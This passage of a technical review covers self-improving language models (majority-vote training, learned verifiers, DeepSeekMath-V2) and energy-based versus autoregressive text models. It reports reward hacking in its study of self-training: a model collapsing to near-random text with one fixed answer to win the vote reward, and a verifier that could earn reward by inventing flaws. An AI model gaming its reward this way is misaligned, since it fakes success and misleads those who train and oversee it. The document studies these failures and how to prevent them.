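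On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels kept improving the model. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Identical answers always win the vote, so this earned the maximum reward.

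He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with a range of rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its samples. They show that these rewards all sharpen the preferences a model starts with. The effect is easy to see in a simple case that Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out. If a problem has two possible answers, one with probability $p$, and three samples vote, training changes the log-odds of that answer on average in proportion to

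$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Training on the majority vote raises an answer's probability if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below. An answer that starts at 60% rises towards 100%, and one that starts at 40% falls towards zero. Single samples eventually become as accurate as the original majority vote, after which training on the vote brings no further improvement.

Sharpening explains why progress stops, but not why a model gives the same answer to different problems. Ding reports that training runs by He and colleagues were stable with 128 or fewer training problems and went wrong with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to all problems sharing some of the network's parameters. With $N$ problems, each receives $1/N$ of the training signal, so the time the model takes to settle on separate answers grows with $N$. A shared bias towards one answer receives signal from every problem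 and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With enough problems, the bias takes over before the model has settled on individual answers.

Simulations confirmed this account. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, the theory's predictions for individual runs of that network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

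Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the damage. A held-out set of 1% of the problems, with labels, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and they could identify that third without labels by how often the majority answer appeared. Taking the votes once from the original model and keeping them fixed was stable and worked about as well as updating them during training, which suggests that the later votes added little information.

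### Absorption, better judging and collapse

A gap can therefore shrink for very different reasons. The table extends the earlier example of a model with a Pass@1 of 40% and a verifier that picks a correct answer on 60% of problems. The figures are invented.

| | Pass@1 | Selected answer correct | Pass@100 | Verification gain | Selection shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 90% | 20 | 30 |
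| The generator absorbs what the judge knew | 60% | 60% | 85% | 0 | 25 |
| The judge improves | 40% | 85% | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| The model gives one answer to every problem | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues' results resemble the second row. The generator improved until using the judge to select answers no longer helped, but this doesn't mean the judge became better at finding the correct answers it used to miss. A collapsed model has neither a gain nor a shortfall, so by both definitions it has closed the gap completely. To show that judging has improved, an experiment has to test the judge directly, preferably on the same candidates before and after training.

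### Knights and Knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a model's own verdicts with training on true labels. It uses logic puzzles in which the solver must work out from islanders' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A program can check the answer to every puzzle, and puzzles with more people are harder.

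Google's Gemma 3 models wrote 8 solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as bad if at least 60% rejected it. Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. In a second version, the judge gave written feedback, the model revised its solution, and training used pairs of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. In the runs below, the models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight.

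| Model and training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 4B, own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| 4B, own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 4B, true labels, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| 4B, own verdicts, then true labels | 82.4% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| 12B, before training | 77.7% | 24.4% | 47.5% |
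| 12B, own verdicts with revision | 84.8% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| 12B, true labels, one round | 86.8% | 27.0% | 53.6% |

The 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of the result with true labels. But training with true labels ran for only one round, without revision, so that result is not the best it could achieve. A further stage of training with true labels, on puzzles with four or five people, raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 46.6% to 53.3%. On puzzles with six to eight people, the two methods matched because neither taught the 12-billion-parameter model much; it gained only about 3 points with either.

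For smaller models, training on their own verdicts was clearly worse than training on true labels. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed at about 20% on the large puzzles however many rounds it trained on its own verdicts, but it reached 30.2% when it trained for one round on its own verdicts and then one on true labels. The 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved on any puzzles. For the larger model, the third round on its own verdicts may not have helped. Its 44.1% was the best result from four threshold settings, and the other three scored below the 43.3% it had reached after two rounds.

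Most of the improvement looks like absorption. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its Pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model more often gave answers it could already reach, but it could solve hardly any new puzzles. It also became better at judging solutions, perhaps because a model that solves these puzzles better can also check them better. In a separate test on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, one round of training cut its false positive rate from 42% to 18% and raised the share of correct solutions it accepted from 52% to 62%. The training puzzles were small, though, and the better judgement helped little on large ones.

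### Rewarding correct verdicts

A more direct approach is to reward the model for judging correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 8 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. The program dropped malformed solutions and problems that the model always got wrong. From the rest it chose 128 solutions to varied problems. Half of these solutions were correct, so that the model could not earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict. The model then judged the solutions and was rewarded only for verdicts that matched the labels, not for solving problems.

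For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models the usual way, by rewarding correct answers. Both kinds of training lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy at judging solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and average accuracy at solving six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
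|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does little to improve a model's judging of solutions, while learning to judge improves its solving. The first claim holds for the two smaller models, and the 3-billion-parameter model got worse at judging. But the largest model gained 4.4 points in judging from learning to solve and 5.0 from learning to judge, a difference too small to support a general rule.

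The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens when trained to judge as when trained to solve, but it did worse on some hard problems, scoring 11.7% rather than 18.1% on the 2025 AIME competition. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

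Training a model to judge solutions may help it solve problems because it often has to work through a problem to decide whether a solution is right. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to better error detection during reasoning. As evidence, they had models continue from partial solutions containing planted mistakes, and the models trained to judge recovered more often.

The smallest model's better judgement also helped it slightly in choosing among its own samples. Adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. Without training in judging, adding the verdicts made no consistent difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

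The labels depend on known answers, so this is not a closed loop. Chen and colleagues show that a model can get more out of known answers if it also uses them to practise judging. The term "self-improvement" covers both closed loops and loops like this one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any loop that runs without continuing human supervision, even if the loop relies on a separate teacher or verifier.

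### Learning from a judge that has seen the solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a model to give more detailed feedback than a correct-or-incorrect label, which doesn't show where a solution goes wrong. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees the reference solution, which makes mistakes much easier to find. The same model then learns to give the feedback and verdicts that the teacher would give, but without seeing the reference. Wu and Raghunathan also reward correct verdicts.

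In tests of the trained verifier, Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and Qwen3-8B revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B normally solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy with the trained verifier reached 5.5%, up to twice the accuracy with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with untrained self-verification and 21.0% with the trained verifier.

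Training improved judging and not just generation, since the generator stayed fixed in these tests. At the same acceptance rate, solutions that the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct as those the untrained verifier accepted. The trained verifier's explanations were also better. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with the true ones, its feedback still added 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's.

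They then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, rewarding it when its final revision was correct. Its accuracy at the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary reinforcement learning instead had no effect.

Most of the improvement in those first attempts came from practice in revising solutions rather than from the trained verifier. Across both groups of problems, training in the loop raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator checked its own work, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

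### Keeping the judge ahead

A fixed judge's feedback becomes less useful as the generator learns to satisfy it, but adding new criteria can keep the generator improving. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B to compare pairs of stories written by the model in training. The judge starts with one criterion and gets another every 100 steps, with the newest carrying half the weight. With a fixed set of criteria, progress stopped within a few hundred steps, but with new ones it continued past 1,000. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Because story quality is a matter of taste, this doesn't show that the method would find errors in mathematics, but it does show that an unchanged judge can remain useful for training beyond a few rounds.

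*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system for writing mathematical proofs, keeps improving its judge, called the verifier, as well. Training began with proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score $s'$. Its reward, $1 - |s' - s|$, is higher the closer $s'$ is to the expert's score $s$. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Using its verdicts in training raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as the meta-verifier rated them, from 0.85 to 0.96.

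The prover learns from the verifier's scores, but it also has to assess its own proof. Its reward is

$$0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{quality of the self-assessment}).$$

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaws, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Without this training, the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

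As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled these without human help. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reading found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, thirty independent readings would catch it 96% of the time, and training on the resulting label teaches the verifier to catch such flaws in a single reading. But if every reading misses a flaw, the system labels the proof correct and trains the verifier to repeat the mistake.

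With a large search, the final model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. These results reflect the whole system, including up to 16 rounds of revision with 64 readings of each proof, so they do not isolate the effect of verifier training. They do show that an autoregressive model can learn to judge its own proofs well enough to guide a long search. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model could usually point out the real flaws in its proofs.

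## How an energy differs from a next-token probability

Every autoregressive language model already defines an energy function, whether or not anyone uses it. The energy of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence:

$$E(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% to the three tokens of an answer, the answer has a probability of 36% and an energy of $0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02$. The partition function $Z(x)$ is 1 because the probabilities of all possible answers already sum to 1.

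This energy ranks answers exactly as the model's own probabilities do, so a common wrong answer has a lower energy than a rare right one. A more useful energy needs another source, such as a separate network trained to score finished answers. In principle, that network can represent the same probabilities as an autoregressive model, but the two differ in which calculations take little compute.

### From an energy back to next-token probabilities

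Any energy over answers of limited length also defines exact next-token probabilities. Give each answer the weight $\exp(-E(x,y))$, and let $W(x, y_1,\dots,y_t)$ be the total weight of all the answers that begin with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_t$. The probability of the next token is its share of the weight that remains:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = \frac{W(x, y_1,\dots,y_t)}{W(x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

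Dai and Du give an example in which an answer can begin with token A or token B. One answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. The energy is therefore 0.92 for the answer that begins with A and 1.61 for each of the others. The three answers that begin with B have a total probability of 0.6, so B is the most likely first token, even though the most likely answer, which has the lowest energy, begins with A. Greedy decoding would choose B and produce an answer half as likely as the most likely one.

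Blondel and colleagues prove that the correspondence is exact in both directions. They split the negative energy of an answer into a score $r$ for each token, which is always possible because the last token can carry the whole amount. An autoregressive model also gives each token a score, $q$, which the softmax turns into a probability. Both scores depend on the problem and the tokens so far. The two models define the same probabilities if

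$$q(y_t) = r(y_t) + \log \sum_{y_{t+1}} \exp q(y_{t+1}),$$

with $q = r$ for the token that ends the answer. The second term is the logarithm of the total weight of everything that could follow $y_t$. In the example, that term is $\log 0.4$ for A and $\log 0.6$ for B. A perfect next-token predictor therefore takes account of how an answer could end before writing the ending.

This bears on a dispute about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training on next-token prediction makes models fail at tasks that require looking ahead. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token predictor does look ahead, so the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that optimum.

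Converting next-token scores to an energy takes far less computation than the reverse. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, it takes on the order of $V \times T$ operations, or 5 million for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Converting an energy to next-token scores requires a sum over completions, which takes on the order of $V^T$ operations, as many as computing the partition function. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the two kinds of model to repayment plans for the same debt, with small instalments for an autoregressive model, one softmax per token, and a single enormous payment at the end for an energy over whole sequences.

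Training can avoid the compute-heavy conversion. If both kinds of model can fit any function and both minimise the negative log-likelihood of the same data, they reach the same minimum, and the autoregressive model learns the results of the sums without anyone computing them. Blondel and colleagues checked this on synthetic languages with few enough tokens to compute the partition function exactly. They trained one Transformer to predict each token from the tokens before it and another to assign an energy after reading the whole sequence. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

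Real networks fit their data imperfectly. Blondel and colleagues measure the resulting error with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same answer. If every next-token score is within $\delta$ of its ideal value, the divergence between the autoregressive model and the energy-based one is at most $2T\delta$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the limit is 10, so the two models' probabilities for a typical answer could differ by a factor of about 22,000. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the limit grows with length, so small errors per token can matter more in long answers.

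A network that outputs an energy may also have an easier function to learn, because it receives the whole answer as input. A next-token predictor must estimate the value of every possible continuation from the preceding tokens alone. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder this estimation is to learn.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Developers often make a model's output less random by raising its token probabilities to some power and rescaling them, which they call lowering the temperature. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers can have the opposite effect on the choice of a token. In the example with tokens A and B, squaring the token probabilities gives

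$$\text{A: } 0.4^2 = 0.16, \qquad \text{B: } 0.6^2 = 0.36,$$

so B's probability rises from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the answers, which is the same as doubling their energies, gives

$$\text{A: } 0.4^2 = 0.16, \qquad \text{B: } 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12,$$

and A now leads with 57%. Sharpening answers favours a token that leads to a few very likely completions. Sharpening tokens favours one whose probability is spread over many unlikely completions.

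Sampling from the sharpened distribution over answers takes a lot of computation, because each token again needs a sum over completions. Dai and Du describe a method by Karan and Du that avoids this sum. It takes an answer, picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to determine whether to keep the new one. The partition function cancels in the comparison. The method improved the reasoning of language models trained only to predict text, without further training or a verifier. Its accuracy on single samples was comparable to that of models trained with reinforcement learning, in the domain they were trained on, and its accuracy over several samples was higher.

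The method uses more computation to get more out of a model's probabilities, but it still depends on those probabilities being a good guide. If the three answers beginning with B are different wordings of the right answer and the one beginning with A is wrong, sharpening whole answers favours the wrong answer, while sharpening tokens or taking a majority vote favours the right one. If A's answer is right and the three B answers are wordings of the same mistake, sharpening whole answers favours the right answer and the other two methods favour the wrong one, even though the energies are the same as before.

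### When scoring is cheap and predicting the next token is not

An autoregressive model estimates the result of the sum over completions directly, without carrying out the sum. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, show that for some energies no network of reasonable size can do this. Their proof uses logical formulas whose variables are either 1 (true) or 0 (false). A valid string is a formula followed by values that make it true, and every invalid string has a weight of zero. Scoring a string is easy because a program only has to evaluate the formula with the given values.

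Predicting the first value is much harder. One of their formulas is

$$(A_1 \text{ or not } A_2 \text{ or } A_3) \text{ and } (A_1 \text{ or not } A_4).$$

Of the 16 ways to set the four variables, 11 make the formula true, and 8 of those set $A_1$ to 1. Since all valid settings are equally likely, the correct probability of a 1 right after the formula is 8/11, or about 73%. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ settings. Even checking whether the probability is above zero requires deciding whether any valid setting has $A_1 = 1$, which is NP-complete, like subset-sum.

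The result assumes that networks whose size and running time grow polynomially with input length cannot solve NP-complete problems, even with the best possible parameters for each length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists believe it too. If it is true, more data or longer training cannot help, because no suitable parameters exist. These networks also cannot estimate the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some Transformer can approximate the scores for any energy as closely as desired. This doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' result, because the Transformer may have to be impractically large.

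Lin and colleagues also prove that any such autoregressive model that assigns nonzero probability to every valid string must assign some invalid string at least as high a probability as a valid one. Its probabilities therefore cannot be used to verify these strings reliably, even though a short program can verify them.

An autoregressive model can still verify a string by giving a verdict after it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that comes very close to this. It writes a random value for each variable in a formula, then checks whether the values make the formula true. If they do, the text ends there; otherwise the model adds one of two extra tokens before ending. All its next-token probabilities take little compute, and its check is always right. But for a formula with 20 variables and one solution, its Pass@1 is only about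 one in a million. A large gap between generation and verification can therefore exist inside an autoregressive model without a separate energy function.

Pachet and Roy use the construction to show that low energies can be hard to find even when they are easy to compute. With $m$ variables, a text containing a solution has a probability of $2^{-m}$ and any other text has half that. The lowest-energy text therefore contains a solution whenever one exists, and finding it is NP-hard. Sampling exactly from the texts of a given length is harder still, because it requires computing probabilities, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions. Pachet and Roy suggest that this difficulty is why language models asked for a line of twelve syllables often miss by one. Replacing next-token prediction with an energy would make such a requirement easier to state, but the program would still have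 to search for a text that meets it.

Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model by what each can compute efficiently. The last column describes the sets of strings to which a model can assign positive probability while assigning zero to all other strings.

| Model | Manageable size | Cheap to score a text | Cheap to sample | Sets of strings it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some of those that a fast program can recognise |
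| Energy over whole sequences | Yes | Yes | No | All of those that a fast program can recognise |
| Autoregressive with hidden text | Yes | No | Yes | All of those whose members have short certificates |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

The greater range of energy-based models did not make them better at modelling ordinary text. In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues' energy-based models predicted new text less well than comparable autoregressive ones. They could not tell whether the architecture, the training method or the optimisation was to blame. A *residual energy*, which corrects an existing language model's probabilities instead of replacing them, worked better:

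$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\exp(-E(y)).$$

The energy-based model improved slightly on the original model $p_0$ with two network architectures and three collections of text. The theorems concern specially constructed strings of unbounded length. Lin and colleagues do not know whether most sets of strings that a fast program can recognise cause the same difficulty.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models are autoregressive models with hidden text, namely their working. Sampling from them is simple, since the model writes some working $z$ and then an answer $y$. But the probability of the answer now includes every piece of working that could have led to it:

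$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model uses one method 60% of the time and then answers "12" with probability 90%, and uses another method the other 40% of the time and then answers "12" with probability 20%. The total probability of "12" is $0.54 + 0.08 = 62\%$. With thousands of tokens of working, there are too many terms to add up, so even the energy the model itself assigns to its final answer takes a lot of computation.

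In exchange, the model can represent probabilities that an autoregressive model cannot represent without hidden text. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text placed after the visible text does not add this ability. For example, an explanation written after an answer cannot affect that answer.

Their proof puts the hidden text before everything else, including the formula. A model can easily choose values first and then write a formula that they satisfy. But if a user supplies the formula, the model has to search for values that satisfy it. It can try the possibilities one at a time in its reasoning tokens, which takes at most 16 attempts for four variables. For the hardest formulas, such as some with 100 variables, no known method avoids a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Reasoning tokens let the model do much more computation before it writes the first token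 of its answer. That may be enough for many problems of ordinary size, but it doesn't make NP-complete problems easy.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who wrote the tutorial on energy-based learning with several colleagues, makes a different argument against generating text token by token. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of 500 tokens contains no mistakes is then

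$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%,$$

and for 2,000 tokens it is about two in a billion. LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, for his company AMI, which builds models of the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still believes large language models will not lead to real intelligence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on mistakes being independent and permanent. In practice they can cluster, because some problems are much harder for a model than others. If one answer in ten has mistakes in 10% of its tokens and the other nine have none, the average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are free of mistakes.

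A model may also recover. If it has a 1% chance of going off course at each token and, once off course, a 10% chance per token of returning, then in the long run it is on course $10/11$ of the time, or about 91%. This share does not fall as the answer gets longer. How well real models recover depends on their training, since reasoning models had little or none of the blind spot that Tsui found in other models.

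Evidence supports a milder form of LeCun's concern. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token after text that people wrote, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way on solutions to programming questions. They then used a network's internal activations to compare the text it generated with real solutions, and found that the difference grew as the generated text got longer. They also cite a 2019 study by Braverman and colleagues, which found that language models become steadily more uncertain about the next token as they continue from their own output. If generated text were indistinguishable from real text, the uncertainty would stay level.

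Predicting one token at a time does not have to cause this drift. Blondel and colleagues cite work by Foster and colleagues showing that imitation learning, which next-token training amounts to, can require no more examples for long sequences than for short ones.

An energy function does not prevent mistakes. If an energy-based model and an autoregressive model define the same probabilities, exact samples from the two contain mistakes equally often. An energy learned from data will also be too low for some answers, and a search for the lowest energy is likely to find them, just as best-of-N finds answers that a reward model scores too highly. An energy over whole answers lets a program go back and change an early token, but an autoregressive model can also revise its answer if trained to.

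### Reinforcement learning towards an energy

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, and the form most often used for language models has an energy-based model as its ideal result. Let $p_0$ be the model before this training, and let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training looks for a model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

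The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best possible model is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

To see why, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ maximizes the objective. The negative reward divided by $\beta$ thus acts as a residual energy on the original model.

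Suppose the original model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong one 80% of the time. If $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of the right answer is $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$ against 0.8 for the wrong one, and the right answer's probability rises to 65%. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 93%. But if a faulty reward model gives the reward of 1 to the wrong answer instead of the right one, the same formula with $\beta = 0.5$ cuts the right answer's probability to 3%.

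A developer who could sample from $p^*$ directly would not need to train anything. The partition function makes direct sampling impractical, so developers use reinforcement learning to train an autoregressive model to approximate $p^*$. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. Dai and Du stress the difference in compute, since training the reward into the generator happens once, while a search for high-scoring answers has to be repeated for each question.

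Best-of-N has a target of the same kind. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$N\,p_0(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{N-1}.$$

This is exactly the optimum of reinforcement learning with a reward of $\log F(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so drawing more candidates has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Selection and fine-tuning can therefore produce the same distribution of answers. In both, any information about correctness that the original model lacked must come from the score. Dai and Du also show that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 for 100 candidates.

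### Fine-tuning without a verifier

Jelassi and colleagues' method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), replaces the score for correctness with a measure of resemblance to real text. For each prompt, the model writes several continuations of just 8 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model reads each prompt and continuation, and its internal activations give a list of numbers, the features $\phi$. Training tries to make the average features of the model's continuations match those of real ones. If the model writes $n$ continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ and the real one is $y$, the reward for continuation $j$ is

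$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k).$$

The first term is larger when the continuation resembles the real one. The second penalises resemblance to the other samples, which discourages the model from writing the same thing every time. Training combines this reward with the ordinary next-token loss, which also favours the real text. The objective differs from the one with the KL penalty because the reward for one sample depends on the others.

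Experiments with Qwen2.5 models compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of reference solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards programs that pass tests. After training on programming questions, EBFT matched or exceeded RLVR on HumanEval, both with greedy decoding and on Pass@16, and outperformed supervised fine-tuning, although its training used no tests.

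RLVR made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much worse at predicting real solutions, while EBFT improved its predictions even more than supervised fine-tuning did. Jelassi and colleagues describe the next-token loss as part of EBFT's objective, yet they also present this result as an improvement in a loss that EBFT does not optimise. The result is still notable because supervised fine-tuning optimises only the next-token loss.

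EBFT can also use data that RLVR cannot, such as raw Python code from GitHub that comes without tests. On this data, it substantially outperformed supervised fine-tuning. It also had the best scores in translation. In programming languages other than Python, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than the original, while EBFT improved it. The gains were consistent across models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

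The energy formulation is not the only source of this improvement, because EBFT learns from reference solutions while RLVR learns from test results. EBFT's features measure how closely a program resembles a reference solution, so a program with one wrong symbol may have almost the same features as the correct version and still fail every test. After training, the model is an ordinary autoregressive model that samples one token at a time. Its higher HumanEval scores show that it writes better programs, but not that it can identify which of its programs are correct.

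The formula for the best model under a reward would hold even if the reward scored wrong answers higher than right ones. Dai and Du similarly caution that writing methods as energies explains how they are related but not which works better. A network trained to rank finished answers by energy might still detect errors that a next-token predictor misses, and so might an Energy-Based Transformer, which predicts by lowering an energy. To do so, either would have to learn something about correctness from its training examples or make better use of the information in a complete answer.

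## Energies that score complete answers

An energy function can score complete answers without generating them. An ordinary language model generates the candidates, which removes the need to sample from the energy function directly.

### Residual energies for text

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020). It read 120 tokens from a book or news article and wrote the next 40. They kept a trained language model $p_{\text{LM}}$ fixed and trained a second network to supply a residual energy $E$. The system multiplies the language model's probabilities by $\exp(-E)$ and then rescales them.

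To train the energy without computing the partition function, they used noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into classification. The network reads either the real continuation of a passage or one that the language model wrote, and estimates the probability that it is real as $1/(1+\exp(E))$. Training minimises

$$\log\big(1+\exp(E(x,y_{\text{real}}))\big) + \log\big(1+\exp(-E(x,y_{\text{LM}}))\big).$$

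For the best possible classifier, $p_{\text{LM}}\exp(-E)$ equals the distribution of real text. For example, if the language model generates a continuation three times as often as people write it, the continuation's energy is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and the factor $\exp(-1.1)$ cuts its probability to a third.

To generate text, the program draws several continuations from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$. Three continuations with energies of 0, 1 and 2 have a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being picked. As the number of continuations grows, the output approaches an exact sample from the residual model.

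The combined model had lower perplexity than ordinary language models, and people preferred its text. Two of those ordinary models had as many parameters as the original model and the energy network together, so extra parameters alone do not explain the result. The perplexities are estimates, because they depend on the partition function. Averaging $\exp(-E)$ over a limited number of samples tends to make the estimated perplexity too low, so Deng and colleagues also calculated an estimate that tends to be too high.

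This energy measures whether text looks real, not whether it is correct. If people make a mistake more often than the language model does, that mistake would get a negative energy, which makes the mistake more likely. Scoring solutions to problems requires labels for correctness instead.

### The Energy Outcome Reward Model

Jiang and colleagues used correct and incorrect solutions instead of real and generated text. Their Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM), a network with only two Transformer layers, reads a question and a complete solution and outputs one energy. *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning* (Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 55 million parameters, but the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues list imply about 600 million. Either way, it is much smaller than the language models whose solutions it scores.

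Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, up to 256 per problem from each model. A comparison with the known answer labelled each one, which produced about 15 million labelled solutions. If $Y_+$ is the set of correct solutions to a problem and $Y_-$ the set of wrong ones, the loss for that problem is

$$\frac{1}{|Y_+||Y_-|}\sum_{y_+\in Y_+}\sum_{y_-\in Y_-}\log\big(1+\exp(E(x,y_+)-E(x,y_-))\big).$$

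Three correct solutions and five wrong ones make 15 pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the summed loss if the correct solution's energy is 2 lower than the wrong one's, and 2.13 if it is 2 higher. Problems with only correct or only wrong solutions have no pairs, so training skips them.

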